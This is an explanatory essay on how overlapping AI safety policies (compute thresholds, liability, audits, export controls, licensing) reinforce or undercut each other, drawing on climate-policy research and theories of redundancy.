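# How overlapping AI safety policies reinforce or cancel each other

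## The five instruments and what each is meant to do

A policy instrument is a way for a government to change behavior, such as a tax, a standard, a license or a rule about who pays for damage. Governments have begun to apply several of these to the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The main worry is catastrophic risk. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, covers a bill now before the US Congress and defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for instance, by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack on its own.

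Five instruments recur in the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026: compute thresholds, liability, audits, export controls and licensing. Two instruments overlap when they apply to the same actor or address the same harm. Overlapping instruments may or may not affect each other's results. Economists have studied this question for decades in climate and environmental policy, but it is new in AI policy.

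Suppose a company is training a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital computer systems. Each of the five instruments would affect that company, if at all, at a different time and in a different way.

### Compute thresholds

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which developers can count. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the state laws of California, New York and Illinois and the main federal drafts all set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the heavier duties apply only to those with large revenues.

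The count is available long before any harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act would cover a company from the moment it started a training run of that size. The rule also needs only one number, which the developer already has. Outsiders can at least check whether the number is plausible, because very large training runs need thousands of specialized chips from a handful of suppliers. *AI regulator's toolbox* (2024), a catalogue of governance practices, estimated that Nvidia designs 80 to 95 percent of AI chips.

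A compute threshold does not reduce risk by itself. The hospital-hacking model is just as dangerous after its developer has counted the operations as it was before. Any reduction in risk comes from the duties that apply once a model crosses the threshold, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. In a bill that contains a compute threshold and an audit, only the audit is a safeguard, and the threshold determines who has to undergo it.

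### Liability

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay the people who suffered it. In the United States most of it comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state courts built up case by case long before AI existed. It covers companies of any size. The usual standard is negligence: the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful. A reader's comment printed with *AI regulator's toolbox* points to related work on insurance and to a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, to apply strict liability to catastrophic AI risks.

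Liability is meant to prevent harm, even though the payment comes afterward. A company that expects to pay for a hospital outage has a reason to spend money on preventing one, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so. No official has to decide in advance what a safe model looks like. Instead, a judge or jury has to work out later what the developer knew, what it did about it, and whether a different choice would have stopped the attack. That last question could be very hard to answer when the developers themselves only partly understand the model's behavior.

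Liability differs from a fine, although both cost the company money. Illinois's new frontier AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, carries civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can seek them, and a company can owe them without having hurt anyone. The software vendor Carahsoft notes in a fact sheet that the Act creates no private right of action, so an injured hospital could not sue under it and would have to rely on ordinary tort law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

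### Audits

In an audit, someone from outside the company inspects its records and practices. Illinois became the first US state to require audits of AI developers when its governor signed the Act in July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Starting January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and it must also send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

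The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The FRONTIER Act would keep that kind of compliance audit for large developers and also require the very largest to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses a developer's risk management. The IVO would apply a more demanding test by judging whether the precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That question is far more open than whether a company followed its framework, and two competent assessors might well answer it differently.

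Audits are meant to work before harm occurs, and they need more inside information than any threshold does, including test results, security records and unredacted documents. They happen at intervals, so a model can change between them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, addressed this by letting a federal official order extra audits after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. Even a good audit produces only a report that somebody has to act on, which is why the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce once it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit duty has not started, so nobody has measured its effect on developers' behavior, and its expected benefit rests on reasoning and on experience with audits in other industries.

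### Export controls

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad. In AI they apply mainly to advanced chips, which means they apply directly to sellers such as Nvidia and indirectly to foreign buyers who want the chips for training. They act before a model exists, earlier than any of the other instruments. They barely affect an American developer training in an American data center. If the hospital-hacking model were being built in China, export controls might be the only US instrument that could hinder it.

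The rule now in force took effect on January 15, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter needs a license before shipping advanced AI chips to China. For chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, officials decide case by case. For stronger ones they start from a presumption of denial. To get the case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a good deal:

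- Its shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.
- The sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips to confirm their specifications.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

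Some of these conditions concern security, and others simply protect American chip buyers. The Bureau's stated aim is to keep the United States technologically ahead, which is related to preventing catastrophes but different enough to make the rule harder to compare with the other instruments. The rule also places a heavy information burden on officials, who must know what the chip can do, where it is going, and who will rent time on it there.

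Congress may soon tighten the rule. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) listed bills that would require location trackers on some chips and give lawmakers more oversight of exports.

### Licensing

Under a licensing rule, a company may not act until a regulator has given permission. For AI, a regulator could license developers, as governments license banks, or approve single large training runs, as they approve clinical trials; *AI regulator's toolbox* describes both. Licensing applies before harm occurs and is the hardest of the five for the regulator to carry out, because the regulator has to judge a model that may not exist yet. It is also the only one of the five that could stop the hospital-hacking model from being trained or released before anyone had proved it dangerous. The same catalogue lists the drawbacks: a few licensed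 firms may dominate the market, regulators may grow overconfident, and companies may use their licensed status to sell products that no regulator has examined.

As of December 2026, no US law requires a license to train or release a model. The only licenses in American AI policy are export licenses for chips, so licensing and export control currently take the same legal form. The FRONTIER Act would add licenses for the verifiers, but not for developers. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days at a time, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This comes close to licensing, but a developer could carry on until the government had made its case, whereas a license applicant must wait until the regulator is satisfied. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

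### Three instruments from environmental policy

Most of what researchers know about combining instruments comes from pollution control, which mainly uses three kinds. A pollution standard sets a limit or method that every plant must follow, such as a maximum amount of soot per hour or a compulsory filter. A carbon tax charges a company for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits and lets it decide how much to cut, so the price is certain but total emissions are not. A cap with tradable permits fixes the total and lets the price vary. The government issues, say, 100 permits for one ton each, and companies that can cut their emissions cheaply sell spare permits to companies that cannot.

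Some AI instruments resemble these. A duty to write a safety framework and pass an audit works much like a standard. Liability is closer to a tax. The reader quoted in *AI regulator's toolbox* argues that if insurers price the risk accurately, a developer's premium rises with the harm it is likely to cause, as a pollution tax would. Tradable permits have no close counterpart. The nearest is the limit on chip shipments to China, but that limit is set as a ratio to American sales, so it grows as they do, and exporters cannot trade it.

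All of this is analogy, and its obvious weak point is measurement. Inspectors can measure carbon dioxide in tons every year, but the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe has no agreed unit, and there may be very few catastrophes from which to estimate it.

### What a large developer faces in December 2026

Legislatures have mostly added new laws to existing ones, and nobody designed the present combination as a whole. Illinois took its definitions, thresholds and structure from California and New York and added an audit requirement, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine showed in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A single bill can also contain several instruments. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has a compute threshold, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders.

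In the first week of December, a large US developer that also sells in Europe is already subject to tort law, to California's frontier law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, and to the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The chip export rules are also in force and matter to the developer if it wants to equip data centers abroad. Two more state laws are signed but not yet in effect. New York's RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and so does most of the Illinois Act, with the audits following a year later. Everything else is pending in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which would displace the core of the state laws, has been before the House since July 23, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules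 for advanced AI* (2026). The rival SAFE AI Act, which would leave states free to go further, is still only an outline, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Senate draft with the duty of care would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. New chip controls are probably closest to passage. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defense bill, one of which would bar sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

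From January, a single incident could fall under several of these instruments. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer loses control of the hospital-hacking model, and patients are injured when the hospital's systems go down. The developer would have to report the incident to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and the patients could sue in tort. Three state agencies would hold much the same account of one event, and the New York and Illinois reports would improve safety only if the agencies there did something with them that California's did not.

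## How to tell whether two policies reinforce or weaken each other

To judge how two policies affect each other, a researcher has to compare four situations: neither policy, policy A alone, policy B alone, and both. Suppose a state that already has liability adds audits, and harm falls. The fall suggests that the audits helped, but the researcher can't tell whether liability made them work better or worse, because nobody has seen what audits would do without liability.

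### The four-way comparison

Let expected harm, the average yearly damage when each possible accident counts in proportion to its probability, be 100 with neither policy. It is 60 with A alone and 50 with B alone, so A removes 40 percent of the harm and B removes half. Under independent action, each policy removes the same share whether or not the other is present. B brings the harm down from 100 to 50, A removes 40 percent of that 50, and 30 remains. As a formula:

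harm with both = (harm with A × harm with B) ÷ harm with neither = 60 × 50 ÷ 100 = 30

The obvious alternative is to add the two reductions, 40 and 50, which predicts that only 10 will remain. The choice between these baselines changes the verdict:

| Harm left with both | Compared with independent action (30) | Compared with adding (10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The policies reinforce each other | They weaken each other |
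| 30 | They act independently | They weaken each other |
| 40 | They weaken each other | They weaken each other |
| 50 | A is redundant, since B alone left 50 | A is redundant |
| 70 | Adding A backfired | Adding A backfired |

Adding the effects of two policies works only if they never prevent the same accident. Suppose that out of 100 hospital hacks, audits would prevent 40 and liability would prevent 50. If the two effects are unrelated, audits would also prevent 40 percent of the 50 hacks that liability would prevent, or 20. Together the policies would then prevent 70 hacks, not 90, and leave 30. Adding can also give an impossible result. If two policies each remove 60 percent of the harm, adding them would leave minus 20 percent. Comparing shares of the harm avoids both problems.

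Adding gives the better forecast in one case, when the two policies' lists do not overlap. If A deals only with biological weapons and B only with cyberattacks, one should expect 10. Comparing shares counts this as reinforcement, which seems fair because each policy covers what the other misses.

Two policies that weaken each other may still be worth having together. If harm is 60 under policy A alone, 50 under policy B alone and 40 under both, then both together are better than either alone. If harm under both is instead 55, whether the second policy backfires depends on which came first. Adding A to B raises harm from 50 to 55, while adding B to A lowers it from 60 to 55.

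Some pairs of policies do not fit the scheme because one cannot work without the other. The 2025 review *Technology innovation and environmental outcomes of road transportation policy instruments* lists "pre-condition" as one of six types of interaction, alongside synergy, addition, overlap, trade-off and backfire. A compute threshold and an audit duty are one such pair, since the threshold only determines who must be audited.

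Researchers can occasionally observe all four situations. In *Economic and behavioural policy coupling has divergent effects on electric vehicle adoption*, Günther, van der Kam and colleagues (2026) asked 1,589 people in Mexico, South Africa, the United States and Britain whether they would buy each of 18 electric cars. Everyone saw the offers under four conditions: no intervention, a carbon tax on gasoline, clearer information about emissions, and both. A high tax multiplied the odds of choosing the car (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by 1.40, and the information multiplied them by 1.26. The study found no significant interaction between the two. The choices were hypothetical, but this is the right design for testing whether two policies reinforce or weaken each other.

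The same researchers then put these preferences into a computer simulation of car sales up to 2050 and compared the two policies' combined effect with the sum of their separate effects, in percentage points. In South Africa the combined effect exceeded the sum by 2.7 points in 2030 and 4.8 in 2035. In Britain it mostly matched the sum or fell short. Günther and colleagues attribute the differences to people influencing one another and to varied responses to the policies. Arithmetic could also explain some of the pattern. If 10 percent of people would buy anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.40 and by 1.26 gives 16.4 percent, slightly above the 15.7 percent reached by adding the separate effects. If 90 percent would buy anyway, it gives 94.1 percent, slightly below the 94.5 percent reached by adding. Buyers follow the same rule in both cases, but the policies seem to reinforce each other in the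 first and weaken each other in the second, so a claim that two policies are "synergistic" means little unless one knows the baseline.

### Sorting combinations by reasoning

Governments can rarely run such an experiment on a whole industry, so scholars of regulation began with theoretical classifications of policy combinations. In *Regulatory pluralism*, Gunningham and Sinclair (1999) asked which mixes of environmental policy instruments are productive, which are counterproductive, and which have effects that depend on the setting. They developed their answer in other works, including the chapter *Smart regulation* (2017). They support it with argument and selected cases but no systematic measurement.

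In their view, some pairs of policies are inherently complementary, meaning they work better together whatever the circumstances. Their example is a compulsory minimum standard plus a voluntary program for companies willing to do more. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, companies volunteered to reduce toxic releases while the existing limits stayed in force. The limits stopped companies outside the program from polluting freely at the volunteers' expense. If the program had asked only for what the limits already required, it would at best have duplicated them.

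Other pairs are inherently counterproductive, or at least wasteful. The main example is adding a standard to an economic instrument such as a carbon tax. A tax saves money by letting the companies that can cut pollution cheaply do most of the cutting, but a uniform standard makes every company meet the same requirement, even where that is expensive.

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons, and the first can cut its emissions for $10 a ton and the second for $50. Under a tax of $30 a ton, the first plant cuts all its emissions and the second pays the tax, so 100 tons remain. If the government also orders each plant to halve its emissions, the first already complies, but the second must cut 50 tons at $50 each, although the tax prices each ton at only $30.

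This pair looks fine in the four-way comparison, because the standard alone would also leave 100 tons and both together leave 50, as independent action predicts. But the pair wastes money. Policies can therefore be "counterproductive" in Gunningham and Sinclair's sense without increasing harm or even weakening each other. If tradable permits replaced the tax, the standard would do worse. The second plant would sell its spare permits to the first, so total emissions would stay at 100 tons (the waterbed effect) and the extra spending would achieve no reduction.

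Gunningham and Sinclair also class legal liability as an economic instrument. By analogy, a detailed safety standard might not be worth adding for AI developers who can already be sued. The analogy holds only to the extent that the threat of lawsuits works like a steady, well-set price, which is doubtful for harms as rare and large as those at issue.

An earlier article, *Designing Smart Regulation*, adds pairs of policies whose combined effect depends on context, often because another policy works against them. For example, Australia asked industry to reduce greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily while giving generous tax subsidies for diesel fuel. The article also describes pairs that clash when a government introduces them together but can work in sequence, with the second introduced only if the first fails.

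Gunningham and Sinclair use this sorting to warn against "smorgasbordism", the mistake of using every complementary instrument when a few would do. Companies can comply with only so many rules, and regulators have limited staff and money. But they make an exception, relevant to AI, for damage that could be catastrophic or irreversible. In those cases, waiting for one instrument to fail before trying the next is too dangerous, and a government may do better to impose several at once. This supports having more than one safeguard, but it does not establish which ones a legislature should choose or when it should stop adding them.

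### Two economic arguments for more than one instrument

Economists long held that each problem needs exactly one policy and that any more are "redundant at best and inefficient at worst", as Paul Ekins, a professor of environmental policy, recalled in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* (2024). The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out a similar rule in the 1950s, that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has separate targets, but his rule sets no maximum.

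The reason is simple algebra. Suppose two instruments, set at levels x₁ and x₂, affect two targets:

y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂

y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂

A government with two targets but only one instrument can hit one target and has to accept whatever happens to the other. With two instruments it can hit both, provided that the instruments do not affect the two targets in the same proportion (that is, ad differs from bc). *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions* (Scott and Stechemesser, 2025) gives the usual climate example, which combines a carbon price to address the damage from emissions with research funding, needed because inventors cannot capture the full value of what they discover.

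Tinbergen's rule assumes that officials know their targets and the effects of each instrument, and that they can set each instrument at any level. AI policy meets none of these conditions well, but the rule still helps distinguish policies that serve different aims from those that serve the same one. The US export rule for chips aims to preserve a technological lead as well as security, and a second aim can justify a second instrument. Incident reports to three state agencies serve one aim in much the same way, so Tinbergen's rule gives no reason for or against having all three. When nobody is sure that the first instrument works, a second one with the same target may be useful in case the first fails.

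The other argument is the theory of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. They showed that when one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is not necessarily best. A policy that would be wasteful in an ideal world may then be an improvement. Lori Bennear and Robert Stavins applied this to environmental policy in 2007, arguing that using several instruments together can be justified when there are several market failures, or when political constraints keep a government from fully using the best single instrument.

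In the example of the two plants, suppose each ton does $60 of damage but voters will not accept a tax above $30. The government is then right to add the standard that forced the second plant to spend $50 a ton, even though it looked wasteful before, because it prevents $60 of damage for $50. Such constraints are common, since according to Scott and Stechemesser few jurisdictions have a carbon price anywhere near the estimated damage.

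This argument holds only if the constraint is real and lasting. If the government could raise the tax to $60, the second plant would also find it cheaper to cut than to pay, and the standard would be redundant. The theory also allows for a second policy that worsens the first policy's defect instead of offsetting it. Someone who wants to add an AI safety rule because liability is imperfect therefore has to say what the imperfection is and how the new rule makes up for it. Finding the size of the gain requires measurement.

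### What climate researchers have measured

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) compared policies that worked alone with policies that were part of a mix. The study drew on about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. It looked first for sudden falls in emissions and then for policies that could explain them, whereas most evaluations start with a policy and estimate its effect.

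The study examined buildings, electricity, industry and transport separately in each country. A statistical model predicted emissions from economic output, population, weather and national trends, and a search algorithm looked for points where actual emissions dropped well below those of comparable countries. It found 69 such drops, averaging 19.4 percent. The study then checked whether the country had introduced or tightened a policy within about two years of each drop. Sixty-three drops matched at least one such policy, and 70 percent of the drops matched two or more.

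Most climate policy instruments showed larger effects in a mix than alone. In the buildings sector, emissions drops that coincided with a ban or phase-out averaged about 32 percent when the ban was part of a mix and 13 percent when it was alone. Taxes were the exception, doing about as well or better alone. In most cases, adding a tax or a cut in fossil fuel subsidies seemed to make other instruments effective.

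This does not prove that climate policies reinforce each other, because a mix contains more policies than a single measure and should achieve more even if its parts act independently. If bans alone cut emissions by 13 percent, partners that would cut them by about 22 percent alone are enough to produce the 32 percent cut without any reinforcement. The average break in buildings was close to that, at 22.7 percent. But that average includes mixes, so single partners may well be weaker, in which case reinforcement would account for some of the 32 percent. The published comparison cannot settle whether it does, because it does not show what the same partners would have done without the ban.

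Stechemesser and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive and acknowledge that one policy may dominate a mix and another may even weaken it. INET Oxford, the institute behind the method, made a stronger claim in a press text, calling subsidies or regulations alone "insufficient". But in the paper's figures for electricity, regulation alone accounts for a third of the successes in developed economies, and subsidies alone account for two thirds in developing ones. That sector has only ten breaks, so neither share deserves much weight.

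Other experts criticized the focus on sudden drops. In comments gathered by the Science Media Centre, Michael Grubb called the study the most sophisticated to date and agreed that large reductions require combinations, but objected that it misses the cumulative effect of thousands of smaller efforts. Bob Ward pointed out that the method credits Britain's carbon price floor but overlooks the 2008 Climate Change Act, which created the country's system of carbon budgets. He thought the study exaggerated how many policies are ineffective. The comparison also covers only successes. A mix that produced no large break does not lower the average for mixes, so we can infer little from the figures about how often a new combination will work.

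Newer studies reach different conclusions. *Effective climate policies for major emission reductions of ozone precursors* (2025) reports larger effects from joint measures in most cases, but it also matches policies to breaks, so the same doubts apply. Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, instead tracked the gradual effect of 3,917 policies in 43 countries. Emissions per unit of economic output fell faster in countries with more policies and stricter ones. They also fell faster in countries that concentrated on fewer types of instrument than in countries with a more even spread. This is compatible with the advantage of mixes within a sector, since a country can specialize and still combine two or three measures where they matter. But it suggests that variety has no value in itself. The result is a correlation, and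 specialized countries may differ in other ways.

Two sources on climate policy deal more directly with pairs of policies. Peña Tello's *Policy interactions and electricity generation sector CO2 emissions* (2025) uses data from 109 countries to compare the combined effects of carbon taxes, emissions trading, renewable auctions and guaranteed renewable prices with their separate effects. Some combinations of carbon pricing and renewable support showed a reduction in emissions, but most combinations did not. He advises caution because the method assumes that a policy has the same effect everywhere. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of reviews, cites an estimate by Midões and colleagues that pairing carbon pricing with renewable support reduces emissions by an extra 6.5 percent on average, though only half of the cases showed any extra reduction.

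Often the data do not include all four situations (neither policy, each one alone, and both together). *The Effect of Pricing Instruments on CO2 Emissions* (Kraynak, Timilsina and Alberini, 2024) estimated that Australia's carbon tax and its support for renewable electricity together reduced emissions per person by 7 percent. This estimate covers only the joint effect, so it does not show whether the two policies reinforced each other.

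Researchers can more easily separate the effects of two policies that start at different times, as China's overlapping permit markets show. In *Interactions Between Multiple Environmental Markets*, Yang and Tol (2025) studied the effect of adding a carbon market to an existing market in pollution permits. They could compare the city of Tianjin, which had both markets in 2013, with ten provinces that had only the pollution market. Sichuan and Fujian, however, started carbon trading and energy-use trading at the same time. Companies there became more profitable, but Yang and Tol could not tell which market was responsible or whether the combination mattered. They also measured company profits rather than pollution, so even the clearer comparisons do not show how overlap affected the environment.

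### Why nobody can yet run this test on AI policy

The OECD paper *The effects of climate policies on emissions* draws on 187 studies and about 450 estimates. AI policy has no comparable body of evidence, and the newness of the laws is only one of the obstacles to building one.

One difficulty is that some of the four situations do not exist. To test whether audits and liability reinforce each other, a researcher would need to compare developers subject to neither, to audits only, to liability only, and to both. In the United States, tort law covers all developers. No state audit duty applies until Illinois's begins in 2028, and it will reach the large frontier developers at about the same time. Developers in other states will not make a good comparison group either, because the same company often sells the same model in several states, so an Illinois audit that makes a model safer will also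 make it safer in Texas.

The records are also short, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not taken effect. Meanwhile, AI systems keep changing, and there is no agreed way to adjust for a new generation that can do more damage than the last. Researchers can adjust climate models for a cold winter or a recession.

Even a long record of catastrophes would not help much in telling whether two policies reinforce or weaken each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there would be ten catastrophes per century with no policy, and that two policies have the effects in the first example. If the policies acted independently, three catastrophes per century would remain. If they weakened each other enough to leave 40 percent of catastrophes, four would remain. Telling these two rates apart by counting catastrophes would take more than two thousand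 years by the usual statistical standards.

Researchers could count something more frequent, such as reported incidents, but a law that makes companies report more of them will raise the count even if the models become safer. There is no agreed alternative. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union on what the documents provide for. Its authors say the scores do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. Two countries could therefore get the same score with very different levels of harm.

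For now, claims about how AI policies interact rest on models and analogy. Small experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers might hide flaws in a mock developer's safety records and ask professional reviewers to assess them, randomly varying whether reviewers follow an audit checklist and whether they could be held liable for what they miss. This would cover all four situations: neither policy, each policy alone, and both together. However, the experiment would measure how many flaws reviewers find, which is only an indirect indication of how many people would be harmed.

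## Duplicate rules and backup rules

"Redundant" has two nearly opposite meanings. In ordinary speech, a redundant rule is one that a legislature could repeal with no effect. Engineers use the word for spare parts that keep a machine running after another part breaks. Laws can be redundant in either sense. A duplicate rule requires what another rule already secures, so it adds cost without improving safety. A backup rule makes a difference only when another rule fails.

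Duplicate rules and backup rules look the same while the first rule is working. Suppose two laws require the developer of the hospital-hacking model to test it before release. If the developer always obeys the first law, the second is a duplicate. But the developer might skip the test because the first law's enforcer is short of staff. The second law is then a backup if it has its own enforcer, even if the two texts are identical. Telling a backup from a duplicate therefore requires asking how the first law could fail and whether the second would still work if it did.

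### The case for backups

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau argued for backups in government. His article opens with an emergency landing in which the plane's rudder had malfunctioned and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this explained its reliability.

Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted each government task to belong to exactly one agency. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about military purchasing, illustrates the danger with a process of 100 steps. If each step works 99 percent of the time and none has a backup, the whole process works only 36.6 percent of the time. Landau's answer drew on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that engineers can build a very reliable system out of unreliable parts if they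 add enough spares. Overlap also exposes mistakes. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million for a rocket launch, and according to Acquisition Talk it could not have known that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

Independent backups can greatly reduce the chance that every safeguard fails. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* uses an example from Jonathan Bendor, who wrote a book on redundancy in government. If a car has two separate brake circuits and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, both fail 1 time in 100. With a third, all fail 1 time in 1,000. Similarly, two independent safety checks that each miss 10 percent of dangerous flaws in AI models would together miss 1 percent.

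Everything depends on the checks being independent. Suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, perhaps because both teams use the same test questions. Those flaws, 2 percent of the total, get past both teams. Each team misses another 8 percent for reasons of its own, and there the misses coincide only by chance:

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 0.02 + 0.0064 ≈ 2.6 percent

The two checks now miss more than two and a half times as many flaws as independent checks would. A third check using the same questions would lower the share of flaws that every check misses only to just over 2 percent, and no number of such checks could bring it lower than that. A third check that missed 10 percent for unrelated reasons would lower it to about 0.3 percent. A government that already has two checks therefore gains more from adding a different one than from adding another copy.

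In the four-way comparison, these two checks weaken each other, because together they miss 2.6 percent of the flaws rather than the 1 percent that independent action predicts. The second check still catches nearly three quarters of what the first one misses, so it could easily be worth adding. The shared fifth is an invented number, and nobody has measured how often two AI safety checks fail together.

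### Sagan's objections

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. His first reason was that an extra safeguard can itself cause a disaster.

The example that Farnam Street quotes from him is about aircraft engines. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also explode and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, which is absurdly high. Destructive failures then have a 4 percent chance per engine and harmless ones 6 percent. The plane crashes if any engine fails destructively or if all of them stop:

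| Engines | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% |

A second engine makes a plane safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than it was with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines rather than three or more.

This is worse than two teams using the same test questions, because a second team with the same blind spot adds little but does no damage. An extra engine can do damage, and an extra guard might be working for terrorists. AI auditors pose a milder version of the problem, because they need to see confidential security records and could leak them. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed lets a developer make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. That reduces the risk of a leak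 but may also make the audit less thorough.

Sagan's next objection was that people, unlike engines, know about their backups and may leave the work to them. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gave the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and Norman guessed that the error slipped through partly because there were so many reviewers. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, similarly criticized earlier theories for taking each agency's behavior as given. In Ting's model, agencies choose how much effort to make and may not want what the government wants. Officials in New York and California may each do less about an AI incident if they assume the other state is already investigating it.

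Sagan also argued that people take more risks when they feel protected. His main case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its rockets. The joint had a second ring as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the rockets at first favored a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. But the cold affected both rings, so the second failed for the same reason as the first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers were following NASA's established rules about which risks were acceptable. Sagan replied that this did not explain why nobody pushed harder for a delay.

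Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, summarized several specialists' replies to Sagan. Yellman thought that Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, focused on each guard's effectiveness, which can rise or fall when a site hires more guards. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job if the others fail. The last point also applies to AI laws. A duty to report incidents can't back up a duty to test models before release, because people file reports only after a model has caused trouble.

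Ghaffarzadegan also built a computer simulation of a country that keeps hiring guards until people feel secure. Each new guard might be an infiltrator, and the government's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target. The decline was worse when guards also relied on one another. Risk-taking left the sites more exposed to infiltrators but did not make the policy backfire on its own. The simulation supports Sagan only for governments that hire faster than they can supervise, because Ghaffarzadegan built that assumption in.

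### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Most research on this question is about road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s. He compared actual road deaths with the number expected from earlier trends and found no overall reduction. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset the extra safety by driving more dangerously.

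Later results are mixed. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more careless. But Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. One of Sagan's examples is also in dispute. He cited research showing that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. But Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 2002 that the caps had reduced children's deaths from aspirin by about a third.

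Some people do take more risks when they are protected, but this does not usually seem to cancel the whole benefit. Whether AI developers would respond this way is unknown. The analogy with drivers is weak in one important respect, because a seat belt protects the driver who takes the risk, whereas an audit can expose a careless developer to penalties and bad publicity. Rules that shield a developer from the consequences of an accident would therefore probably encourage more risk-taking than rules that make its mistakes easier to find. An executive might still approve a risky release because they believe the auditor would have caught anything serious, much as the rocket managers trusted the second ring.

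### Duplicates and backups in three state laws

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois place these main duties on large developers:

| Duty or penalty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
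| Summarize risks from using its own models internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File details of the company's ownership | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |
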